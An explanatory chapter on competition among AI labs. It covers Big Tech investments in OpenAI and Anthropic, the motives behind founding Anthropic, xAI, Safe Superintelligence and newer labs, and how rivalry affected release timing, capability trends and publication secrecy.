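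By then other labs had similar partners. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered five companies to hand over information about their partnerships. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), covers Microsoft's $13.75 billion investment in OpenAI. It also covers two investments in Anthropic, $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google, which was therefore helping to fund a competitor.

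The staff found that the investors had received large shareholdings and rights to some of the labs' revenue, and in some cases exclusive rights or a say in how the lab was run. The labs had to spend a large part of the money on their investors' cloud services, which the staff called circular spending. If, for example, a cloud company invested $1 billion and the lab had to spend $700 million of it on that company's computers, most of the cash would soon return to the company as sales. The company would still have to provide the computing, but it would risk less than the full $1 billion.

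The staff were concerned about three possible effects:

- A cloud company might favour its partner and give other AI developers less access to chips.
- A lab could find it hard to leave, because of its contract and because its software was built for one company's systems.
- The investor could see confidential details of a lab's models, finances and customers, and use them to build competing products. All three cloud companies were developing AI models of their own.

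The staff did not find that any of this had harmed competition, and they said they had not assessed whether anyone had broken the law. Two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted to publish the report, but Ferguson (2025) disagreed with parts of it in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*.

Such deals are hard to judge without considering what would have happened otherwise. OpenAI could probably not have trained GPT-3 on donations, so the partnership with Microsoft gave Google a strong competitor in AI models that it might not have had. It also helped Microsoft, already a large cloud company, grow. Someone who mainly feared Google would call the partnership a success, but someone who feared concentrated power in general, as OpenAI's founders said they did, would also have to consider Microsoft's added power.

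### Looser terms since 2025

OpenAI later used its success to get better terms. In October 2025 it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* reports that this removed the limit on investors' profits and left the nonprofit with a 26% stake. The nonprofit therefore exchanged its claim to all profits above the limit for that stake. Microsoft's share was roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, according to OpenAI.

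Microsoft (2025) announced that, as part of the same agreement, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services and Microsoft lost its right to be offered OpenAI's computing contracts first. By then, OpenAI needed more computing power than one supplier could provide. It agreed to a $50 billion deal with Amazon in February 2026, and Microsoft reportedly considered suing.

The two companies settled the matter on 27 April 2026. OpenAI may now sell its products through any cloud company, although they will normally appear on Azure first. According to Microsoft (2026), its licence to OpenAI's models lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and it will receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, up to a total cap. That share is 20%, according to a person familiar with the deal cited in The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026).

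The agreement also ended the "AGI clause", which would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology once the lab built a system that outperformed people at most economically valuable work. The clause had protected the founders' original aim by keeping the most powerful technology out of a big company's hands, but it put Microsoft's whole investment at risk. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times that the company had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty".

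Microsoft now depends on OpenAI too. It earned $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, which Bloomberg estimated was more than half of its AI revenue (The Next Web, *Microsoft’s AI business is booming*). In the following quarter it earned $10 billion from OpenAI, about 11% of its total revenue and more than it made from Xbox or from search and advertising (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). Its stake in OpenAI had fallen to 24% by the end of September (Infobae, 2026, *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre*).

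Microsoft has started to spread its risk. It is moving to a mixture of its own and other companies' models, and its stake in Anthropic added $3.2 billion to its profit in a single quarter, according to Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026).

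## Why more labs followed: Anthropic, xAI and later founders

By the end of 2020 OpenAI had trained GPT-3 and had Microsoft's funding, so people who worried about the leading lab began to worry about OpenAI. Several researchers who had built its models left to found Anthropic. Musk, who had funded OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, started xAI in 2023 to compete with both. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. Much like Altman in 2015, Anthropic's founders and Musk reasoned that powerful AI was coming anyway, and they did not trust the people leading the field to build it. Former colleagues and opponents also describe quarrels over credit, rank and control.

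### Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah left OpenAI in December 2020 and founded Anthropic a month later, according to Financial Express' *How seven OpenAI defectors built Anthropic into a trillion-dollar AI contender* (2026). Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president of research, and some of the group had led the work on GPT-3. They saw OpenAI as their rival and hardly mentioned Google in their explanations.

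In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Amodei explained why he left OpenAI. He wanted powerful AI to be developed cautiously and honestly, with safety treated as more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting". He thought it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to leave with people he trusted. He denied that the group had left because of the deal with Microsoft or because they disliked selling AI, pointing out that they had built GPT-3 and he had helped to commercialise it.

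Daniela Amodei told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that Anthropic's founders were running towards something, not away from something. Her brother Dario was blunter in June 2026, asking why anyone would argue with people when "you don't trust them" (Business Today, 2026).

In a 2026 *Wall Street Journal* article reposted by To Vima, Keach Hagey and Berber Jin tell a more personal story of years of quarrels, based on accounts from current and former employees of both companies. In 2018 Amodei agreed to stay at OpenAI if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. He then learned that Altman had told those two they could fire Altman if he did a bad job. Amodei also kept Brockman off the language-model project and was angry that Brockman and Altman had left him out of a meeting with former President Obama. Altman later accused the Amodeis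 of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board, which they denied. When Altman asked Amodei to stay in late 2020, Amodei said he would do so only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman.

Some of these quarrels were about principle. In 2017 Brockman suggested that OpenAI could sell AGI to governments, including Russia's and China's. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered quitting. Before he left, he wrote a memo contrasting companies that sell products with companies that do safety research for the public good, and he put the ideal mix at 25% products and 75% safety research. But the fight over Brockman's place on the language project does not look like a disagreement about safety. According to the insiders' account, Amodei did distrust OpenAI's leaders, as he claimed, and he also wanted more authority than they would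 give him.

After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it discussed a merger with Anthropic that could have put Amodei in charge of both labs. Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* reports Sutskever's testimony that Anthropic was excited about the idea at first. The talks ended without a merger, and Altman returned to OpenAI.

### The "race to the top"

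Anthropic's founders had to explain why people who feared AI should build more of it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) first argues that safety research needs large models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers can't study them properly in small models. Some safety methods, such as Constitutional AI, also need large models. In Constitutional AI, a model judges its own answers against written principles and learns from those judgements. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone will need one to demonstrate the danger.

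This is a stronger reason to own a frontier model than to sell one. The "race to the top" is Amodei's argument that a successful company can also change its rivals. He described how this would work on the Lex Fridman Podcast. A lab adopts a safer practice, which helps it attract customers and researchers. Rivals copy the practice to avoid losing them. The lab loses its advantage and looks for another improvement, and the general standard rises again.

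His example was OpenAI's model spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI published it in 2024, more than a year after Anthropic described training a model on written principles. Amodei said it did not matter who won such a race "as long as everyone is copying everyone else's good practices". A lab with weak models would have few customers, and its rivals could ignore it.

For the argument to work, several things must be true:

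- Safer practices must bring in customers or staff. A bank will pay for a model that does not leak its data. It has less reason to pay extra for protection against a catastrophe that would hit its competitors equally.
- Rivals must copy the substance of a practice as well as its name.
- They must do so because of the lab's example, and not because of something that would have moved them anyway.
- The lab must not speed up AI development so much that the lost time outweighs the better practices.

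A new lab could persuade others to spend a larger share of their budgets on safety and still reduce the total spent before AGI, if the added competition made AGI arrive sooner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that labs would spend 5% of their budgets on safety during the ten years before AGI, for a total of half of one year's budget. If a new lab's example raises the share to 10% but competition brings AGI in four years, the total falls to 0.4 of a year's budget. With constant budgets, doubling the share increases the total only if the time available shrinks by less than half. Real budgets grow, however, and safety research on later, stronger models may be worth more than earlier work, as Anthropic's founders would point out.

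### Has it worked?

There is some evidence that rivals copied Anthropic. It published a safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI published one that December, and Google DeepMind did so the following May. But Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that similar frameworks do not prove that Anthropic caused the others to adopt theirs, because all the labs were under the same pressure from regulators. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, for example, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks. Anthropic probably influenced the form and timing of its rivals' policies, but some of them would have written one without its example. Anthropic has since loosened some of its own commitments.

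The evidence on speed is less favourable. In 2023 Anthropic acknowledged that research motivated by safety could accelerate the deployment of dangerous technology. It said it generally did not publish work on making models more capable, and had held back the first version of Claude in 2022. Some early backers, including Dustin Moskovitz, understood that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier. Some employees have said this was a strategy at the time and never a commitment. It had ended by early 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and Anthropic's models have often led since.

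Anthropic's plans now depend on developing AI even faster. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock market prospectus, TheZvi concludes that the business plan centers on using AI to build better AI. Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. The nonprofit evaluator METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help, according to WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*.

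Nobody knows how much sooner AGI will arrive because Anthropic exists. OpenAI and Google would have kept developing AI without it, and some of its founders would probably have built the same models at OpenAI. But Anthropic often has the strongest model, which gives its rivals a reason to hurry, whatever its founders intended.

Critics also object that any lab can use this argument about any other. In The Week's *Anthropic*, a collection of press comment, Jasmine Sun of *The New York Times* says Amodei seems convinced that powerful AI might destroy humanity and that survival depends on his company building it before less responsible competitors do. OpenAI's founders had thought much the same about Google, and if every lab believes it is the responsible one, that belief gives none of them a reason to stop.

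Some Anthropic staff have stopped believing the company's reasons for founding a rival lab. WPXI reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that both Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Amodei responded with an essay calling for the industry to slow down.

An Nvidia spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Amodei's lobbying amounted to regulatory capture, meaning rules that favour established companies, and was "not a 'race to the top'". Nvidia had its own reasons to object, because it sells chips and Amodei had called for limits on selling them to China. Still, a lab that asks for expensive safety rules may sincerely want them and also benefit when smaller competitors cannot afford to comply.

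Amodei's position had not changed when Anthropic went public in November 2026. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that he said he wanted to improve the whole industry whether or not his own company was ahead. That position will be tested when Anthropic loses its lead by adopting a safer practice that no rival copies.

### Google's money in Anthropic

Anthropic's first backers were mostly rich individuals who worried about AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led its first funding round of $124 million in 2021. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed in fraud, supplied most of the next $580 million. Anthropic then needed more money than such backers could provide, so it turned to Google and Amazon.

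Google had invested more than $3 billion in Anthropic and owned 14% of it, according to 2025 court papers reported by Data Center Dynamics. The agreement capped Google's stake at 15% and gave it no votes, board seat or right to observe board meetings. In April 2026 Google agreed to invest up to $40 billion more, and Amazon up to $25 billion, according to Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* (2026). By the end of June Anthropic had raised $141 billion, more than a thousand times its first round.

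The stock market listing on 19 November raised another $81.3 billion. At the same time, Google led a group of technology companies that bought $26 billion of shares in a separate sale, which raised its stake from about 12.6% to 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. Amazon's stake is 14.7%, and each dollar on the share price is worth about $1.8 billion to Google, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Google's shares, which still carry no votes, were therefore worth about $150 billion at the offer price of $83.

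Google's influence comes more from its other roles as Anthropic's cloud supplier and sales channel. Anthropic has promised to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud computing, even if it doesn't use all the capacity. In 2025 it made 47% of its sales through Google's and Amazon's cloud services, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Anthropic warned in the prospectus that this dependence could create conflicts of interest and affect its access to computing.

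Google therefore profits if Anthropic beats it with a better model. Anthropic still makes its own decisions, but its success adds to Google's wealth and reach, much as OpenAI's success did for Microsoft.

### xAI and the call for a pause

In February 2023 Musk wrote on Twitter that he had created OpenAI as a nonprofit counterweight to Google, and that it had become a "maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft". In April he told Fox News that he would create a third option. He accused OpenAI of training its chatbot to be politically correct, which he thought would teach it to lie. He wanted an AI that sought the truth and tried to understand the universe. He argued that such a system would be unlikely to wipe out humans because they are an interesting part of the universe.

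That is a weak safety argument, because a curious AI might find people interesting without caring whether they were free or happy. Musk's fear of concentrated power was more consistent, since he had said similar things about Google for ten years.

Many people doubted Musk's motives because of the timing. He registered X.AI in Nevada on 9 March 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he had helped to fund, published an open letter with his signature, calling on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. xAI had no model, so the pause would hardly have slowed it and would have given it time to catch up.

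Musk had a clear conflict of interest, but he may have been sincere. He had warned about AI since at least 2014, and prominent scientists who weren't starting an AI company also signed the letter. When he presented xAI in July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic. Altman had told him almost the same thing before they founded OpenAI.

xAI raised about $12 billion in 2024. Musk merged it with his social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026 in a deal that valued it at $250 billion. SpaceX's own stock market listing in June raised $85.7 billion, according to Moran. In 2018 Musk had wanted to attach OpenAI to Tesla. With xAI he got roughly that arrangement at SpaceX.

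OpenAI and Microsoft argued in court that Musk had sued to gain an advantage for xAI, his competing lab, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). They were defending themselves against his claims, but he had also led a $97.4 billion bid for control of OpenAI in February 2025, which its board rejected. He would have had less reason to try to buy OpenAI if he had objected only to its pursuit of profit.

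### Safe Superintelligence and the plan to sell nothing

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross, an investor who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. They said their first product would be superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and that they would release nothing earlier so that commercial pressure could not rush their work. Sutskever hoped to stay out of the competition for customers that Amodei hoped to use to influence rivals.

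His public explanation did not criticise OpenAI, and when he left in May 2024 he wrote that he was confident it would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. But in an October 2025 deposition he confirmed that he had told OpenAI's independent directors, before they dismissed Altman, that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying". His memo to them was mainly about honesty and management, though one complaint concerned whether a new model had to go through OpenAI's safety review. He also admitted relying heavily on secondhand information. There is good evidence that he distrusted Altman, but he has not given that as his reason for starting the lab.

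The plan appealed to investors. Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in September 2024 and another $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. Alphabet and Nvidia reportedly invested, which would give Google a stake in this rival too.

The lab still had to compete for people, even without a product. Meta tried to buy it in 2025. Sutskever refused, but Gross left for Meta and Sutskever took over as chief executive. The plan also had a safety weakness, because a lab that releases nothing cannot learn from the mistakes its systems make in ordinary use. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he might release systems gradually after all. He said that AGI could take longer than expected, and that it would be useful for people to see powerful AI in practice before it became much stronger.

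### Meta, Thinking Machines and newer labs

Mark Zuckerberg already had a large research group, but Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed developers in April 2025. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, took charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Altman said Meta offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Zuckerberg presents widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against a future controlled by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. Altman had promised "individual empowerment" in 2015. Like Altman then, Zuckerberg would keep a great deal of power himself, since he holds a majority of Meta's votes.

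Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. She had supplied most of the evidence for Sutskever's memo about Altman, but she said her new company would offer AI that people could understand better and adapt to their own needs. It raised $2 billion in July 2025, before it had a product. Its co-founder Andrew Tulloch, whose pay at Facebook had worried Brockman in 2016, returned to Facebook in October 2025. Two other co-founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

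Several newer labs began with a disagreement about research:

- Yann LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, because he thinks language models alone will not lead to human-level intelligence. It raised about $1 billion in March 2026.
- David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn from their own experience more than from human text.
- Former researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind started Periodic Labs, which uses AI to run experiments in physics and chemistry, with $300 million.
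- Reflection AI, which two former DeepMind researchers founded, raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open models that could compete with China's.

### Four motives, and the evidence for each

The founders started their labs mostly because they feared a rival's power, distrusted how a rival handled safety, saw a commercial opportunity, or wanted personal control. The table shows how well each reason is documented.

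| Lab | Rival's power | Rival's safety | Commercial opportunity | Personal control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Little evidence | Stated by Amodei, supported by insiders | Amodei denies that selling AI caused the split | Insiders describe a struggle over authority |
| xAI | Stated by Musk about Google and Microsoft | Stated by Musk about both rivals | Alleged by OpenAI and Microsoft | Musk's emails of 2017 and his bid for OpenAI |
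| Safe Superintelligence | Little evidence | Sworn evidence of distrust, but not his stated reason | Put off by design | Little evidence |
| Meta's new lab | Stated by Zuckerberg | Little evidence | Strong, after Llama 4 | Zuckerberg's majority of votes |
| Thinking Machines | Little evidence | Inferred from Murati's part in the memo | Stated through its product plans | Murati's board vote reportedly outweighs all the others |

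Founders rarely give money as a reason for starting a lab, so their not mentioning it is weak evidence that it didn't matter. Anthropic's founders gave up senior jobs at a rising company and could not have known in 2021 that they would become billionaires. They have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. But by 2025 investors were willing to put billions into a well-known researcher's company before it had a product, which makes it much harder to tell whether founders since then have acted on principle or for money.

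Control is easier to document because companies have to put it in writing. A single share gives Anthropic's seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. They own only about 10% of the company, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Musk asked for a similar majority at OpenAI in 2017.

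The founders can argue that this protects safety from shareholders who want quick profits. A trust whose five members have no financial stake also elects most of the board, but TheZvi notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that public shareholders must simply trust seven people to always do the right thing. The arrangement is less personal than the one Musk wanted, since the seven must agree and their special share begins to lapse if fewer than three remain.

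## How competition changed when AI systems were released and what was published

Google had a capable chatbot almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but kept it from the public. Less than four months after ChatGPT's release, anyone in the United States or Britain could sign up to use a Google chatbot. Competition clearly affected when companies released their systems. Its effect on how fast those systems improved is harder to judge, because chips also became cheaper and training methods better in the same years.

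### Why a leading firm may hold back

A firm's incentive to innovate is the difference between its profit if it invests in research and its profit if it does not, as Gilbert explains in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006). In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that this difference is smaller for a monopolist, because part of what it earns from a new product only replaces what it was already earning from the old one. Economists call this the replacement effect. Arrow concluded that monopoly power before an invention is "a strong disincentive to further innovation" (quoted by the Minneapolis Fed).

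Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot would bring in $30 billion a year and cost $10 billion to run. A start-up with no search business would make $20 billion a year by releasing it. A search company would make the same $20 billion but lose $25 billion in advertising profits, because people who used the chatbot would search less. Releasing it would leave the search company $5 billion a year worse off, so it waits.

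If the start-up goes ahead, the search company loses the $25 billion whatever it does, but it can win half of the chatbot revenue by releasing its own version at the same running cost.

| Situation | Search company's profit if it waits | Its profit if it releases a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No rival has a chatbot | $100 billion | $95 billion |
| A rival has released one | $75 billion | $80 billion |

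The technology is the same in both rows, and only the rival's decision differs. Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that a monopolist who expects a newcomer can have a stronger incentive than the newcomer, because it has a monopoly to defend.

Economists associate the opposite view with Joseph Schumpeter, who thought that large firms with market power were better at innovation. Such firms can pay for research out of their profits and can expect to keep much of what it earns. Baker (2007) notes that, because of this disagreement, some commentators reserve judgement on whether enforcing competition law is good for innovation.

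Google's advertising profits paid for the research that produced the transformer, as Schumpeter would have expected, but the company was then slow to turn that research into a product that might compete with search, as Arrow would have.

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, found that innovation first rises and then falls as competition increases. They explain this with a model of firms that are either level with their rivals or behind them. When two firms are level, tougher competition lowers both firms' profits until one gets ahead, so both innovate more. Tougher competition discourages a firm that is behind, because catching up would only bring it into a market where profits are already thin. As competition increases, the average gap between leaders and followers grows and more firms are behind, so the discouraging effect eventually outweighs the incentive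 to get ahead.

Aghion and colleagues tested the inverted-U relationship between competition and innovation on British firms, using the firms' US patents. The relationship may not hold everywhere, since Aamir Hashmi found a mildly negative one in American data in 2013. AI labs also behave differently from the laggards in the model. Meta spent far more on AI after its Llama 4 models disappointed people, and investors gave billions to labs that had no product. A firm that is behind may still think it worth competing if the reward for building AGI first is large enough.

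### Meena, LaMDA and the reasons for waiting

Google described Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, in January 2020. Its researchers asked people to judge whether each reply made sense and was specific to the conversation. Meena scored 79% on a combination of the two, compared with 86% for humans and 56% for the best existing chatbot they tested. Google said it would not release even a demonstration until it had done more work on safety and bias.

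LaMDA, its successor, grew to 137 billion parameters. Sundar Pichai introduced it in May 2021 with a demonstration in which it answered questions as the planet Pluto. In August 2022 Google began letting small groups try it in an app that restricted what they could discuss.

Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, two of the researchers behind these systems, pressed Google to release their chatbot and left to found Character.AI after managers stalled it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article that Fox Business republished as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*.

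At a staff meeting in December 2022, an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity with LaMDA. Jeff Dean, one of the company's leaders, answered that Google had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", Entrepreneur reports, citing CNBC. Chatbots produced confident-sounding falsehoods and could generate biased or hateful text, and people relied on Google for correct answers.

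Meta's experience with Galactica, a model for scientific writing, showed that the fear was realistic. Meta put Galactica online two weeks before ChatGPT came out and withdrew the public demonstration after three days of complaints about invented facts.

Outsiders put more weight on money. Grant and Metz of *The New York Times* noted that digital advertising had supplied more than 80% of Google's revenue the year before. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee who ran a start-up with similar technology, told them that someone who gets a perfect answer will not click on advertisements. Chatbot answers were also expensive. John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search.

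No public document shows a Google executive proposing to hold back a chatbot to protect search advertising, so the evidence for the replacement effect in its narrow form is indirect. But a new product can also damage a company's reputation, and in 2022 Google had more than 20 years of reputation at risk while OpenAI had little. Dean's explanation therefore describes much the same incentive as Arrow's, except that the incumbent is protecting trust rather than profits.

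Google may also have overestimated the danger to its revenue. Its search advertising sales rose from about $162 billion in 2022 to $198 billion in 2024, when hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots.

### Google's "code red" and the merger

By late December 2022, Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. According to Grant and Metz, Pichai changed the work of numerous groups, and staff from research, Trust and Safety, and other departments moved to build AI products in time for a conference in May.

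The US Justice Department later used the episode in its antitrust case about Google's search business. According to Fortune (2023), the department argued that Google had hesitated until Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and plans for its search engine, Bing, became public. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran search at Google, testified that the company had kept its technology "behind the covers" while gradually developing it. The department's timing is slightly off, since the code red came before Microsoft announced the new Bing, but the sequence of events fits its general claim that a rival's product changed Google's behaviour.

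LaMDA still had the same known faults as it had weeks earlier, but a competitor had since released a chatbot with similar faults, and people loved it anyway. Google now had more to lose by waiting, and new evidence that users would forgive mistakes. Both were reasons to release earlier, and the record does not show which mattered more.

Pichai announced Google's chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. Microsoft presented its new Bing the next day, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said it would "make Google dance", as Holmes recalls in The Information. An advertisement for Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Alphabet then lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day. Microsoft's demonstration had also contained errors, including wrong figures from a clothing company's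 accounts, but its shares did not fall in the same way, evidently because investors thought Google had more to lose.

Employees called the launch "demoralizing" and asked Pichai about his plans at a meeting on 2 March. Mollman (2023) reports that they were told Bard was a companion and not a search tool, which distanced it somewhat from the search business that funded the company. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March. Staff who had reviewed its risks concluded that it could cause harm, but the head of their group overruled them, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in The Week's *AI*.

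In April 2023 Pichai merged Google Brain and DeepMind under Demis Hassabis, which let Google concentrate its people and computers on one large model, Gemini, announced that December. In May 2024 Google began putting AI-written answers above its search results for American users, and within days one recommended using glue to keep cheese on a pizza. Dean had cited this kind of error as a reason for caution, but Google now accepted it in search, its most valuable product.

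### OpenAI's turn

Google took more than two years to regain first place. In March 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro became the first Google model to lead Epoch AI's index of capabilities, but OpenAI overtook it within about three weeks. Google retook the lead with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November.

On 1 December 2025 Sam Altman declared a code red in a memo to OpenAI's staff. He called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and told employees to delay other projects, including AI agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Goldman (2025) compared the memo with Google's code red three years earlier. OpenAI was now the firm with hundreds of millions of users to protect. Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said publicly that the code red would make the company focus, as Nolan reports in *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will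 force the company to* (2025).

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo, and its Pro version took first place from Gemini 3 Pro. Ten days is far too short to train such a model, so at most the memo affected the final adjustments and the release date.

Competitive pressure does not always speed up releases. In August 2026, Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule while OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

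### More releases, smaller steps

Labs now release models far more often than they did. The dates and scores below, for OpenAI's main numbered models, are Epoch AI's.

| Model | Release date | Days since the model above | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | | 126.2 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 877 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 98 | 149.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 28 | 153.3 |
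| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 84 | 156.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 | 158.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 77 | 161.1 |

After GPT-5, OpenAI released a new numbered model every 67 days on average, about a thirteenth of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. But each improved much less on the one before, so the score rose only about a fifth faster, by about 12 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 compared with about 10 from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The gap before GPT-5 is long partly because OpenAI released GPT-4o, o1 and o3 in between without giving them a new GPT number.

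Same-day launches, which people often cite as a sign of racing, were about as common in 2026 as chance would produce. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex both came out on 5 February, and OpenAI and Meta both released models on 9 July, a day after xAI. Epoch AI's data contain 51 release days by 13 companies between 1 January and 13 August 2026, counting a company once for each day on which it released something. If the companies had picked weekdays at random, about seven pairs would have shared a date, and six did. Some labs may have timed a particular launch to spoil a rival's, but the release dates as a whole are no evidence that they did.

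The Decoder notes that the much shorter leads on the index since GPT-4's year in first place could mean either that GPT-4 was exceptional or that competition became fiercer afterwards. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's lead with a score of 126.5 against 126.2, which was effectively a tie because the margin of error was several points either way. Epoch AI counts any increase as a new lead, and says that some leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

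### Competition, chips and better methods

The top score on the index rose by 6 points a year among the older kind of language model and has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and the training process rewards the correct ones.

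Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of AI progress and found acceleration in three. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as others. The result held after the researchers adjusted for frequent releases, which can look like faster progress. The three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine learning problems with only five attempts at each, showed no acceleration.

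The timing suggests that the new method directly caused the faster trend. Competition had intensified by early 2023, when Google was on alert and Anthropic, Meta and others were spending heavily, yet no company beat GPT-4's score for almost a year. The faster trend began with a technical advance about 21 months after Google's code red.

Competition probably mattered more to how fast the method spread. OpenAI did not publish a full account of how it trained o1, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, just over four months after OpenAI's first. Google had one at about the same time, and Anthropic followed in February 2025. If the field had had a single leader, the method might have stayed in one company's products for years.

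Older estimates give a rough idea of how much money, chips and methods each contributed. Training compute for notable models was growing about fourfold a year up to 2023. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2022 that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years, which is a factor of 1.3 a year. Developers must have supplied the remaining factor of about 3 by spending more. In 2024 Anson Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of language performance about every eight months, which is worth a factor of 2.8 a year. Multiplying the three gives

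3 × 1.3 × 2.8 ≈ 11

so developers could do each year what would have taken eleven times the compute the year before. On a logarithmic scale, extra spending accounts for about 45% of this growth, better methods for 43% and cheaper chips for 12%. The estimate for methods is very uncertain, with a plausible range from five to fourteen months.

Rivalry between labs has much more to do with spending than with the price of chips, at least in the short run. Alphabet's capital expenditure, most of which now goes on servers and data centres, was about $32 billion in both 2022 and 2023, then rose to $53 billion in 2024 and $91 billion in 2025. In July 2024 Pichai told investors that spending too little was a much bigger risk than spending too much. A company with no rivals would have less reason to think so, although customers' demand for AI would have justified some of the increase.

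AI itself is a newer cause of speed, and METR credits it for much of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress. According to Globaia, METR also said that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal.

### What the labs stopped publishing

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, the sources of its training text and the compute used to train it. The GPT-4 report of March 2023 left out all of these, as well as the hardware and the training method, citing the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models.

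In a 2016 email to Musk, Ilya Sutskever defended future secrecy at OpenAI almost entirely on grounds of safety. When OpenAI did become secretive, he told *The Verge* that it had been wrong to share its research openly. He said competition was still a more important reason for secrecy than safety, though he expected that to change.

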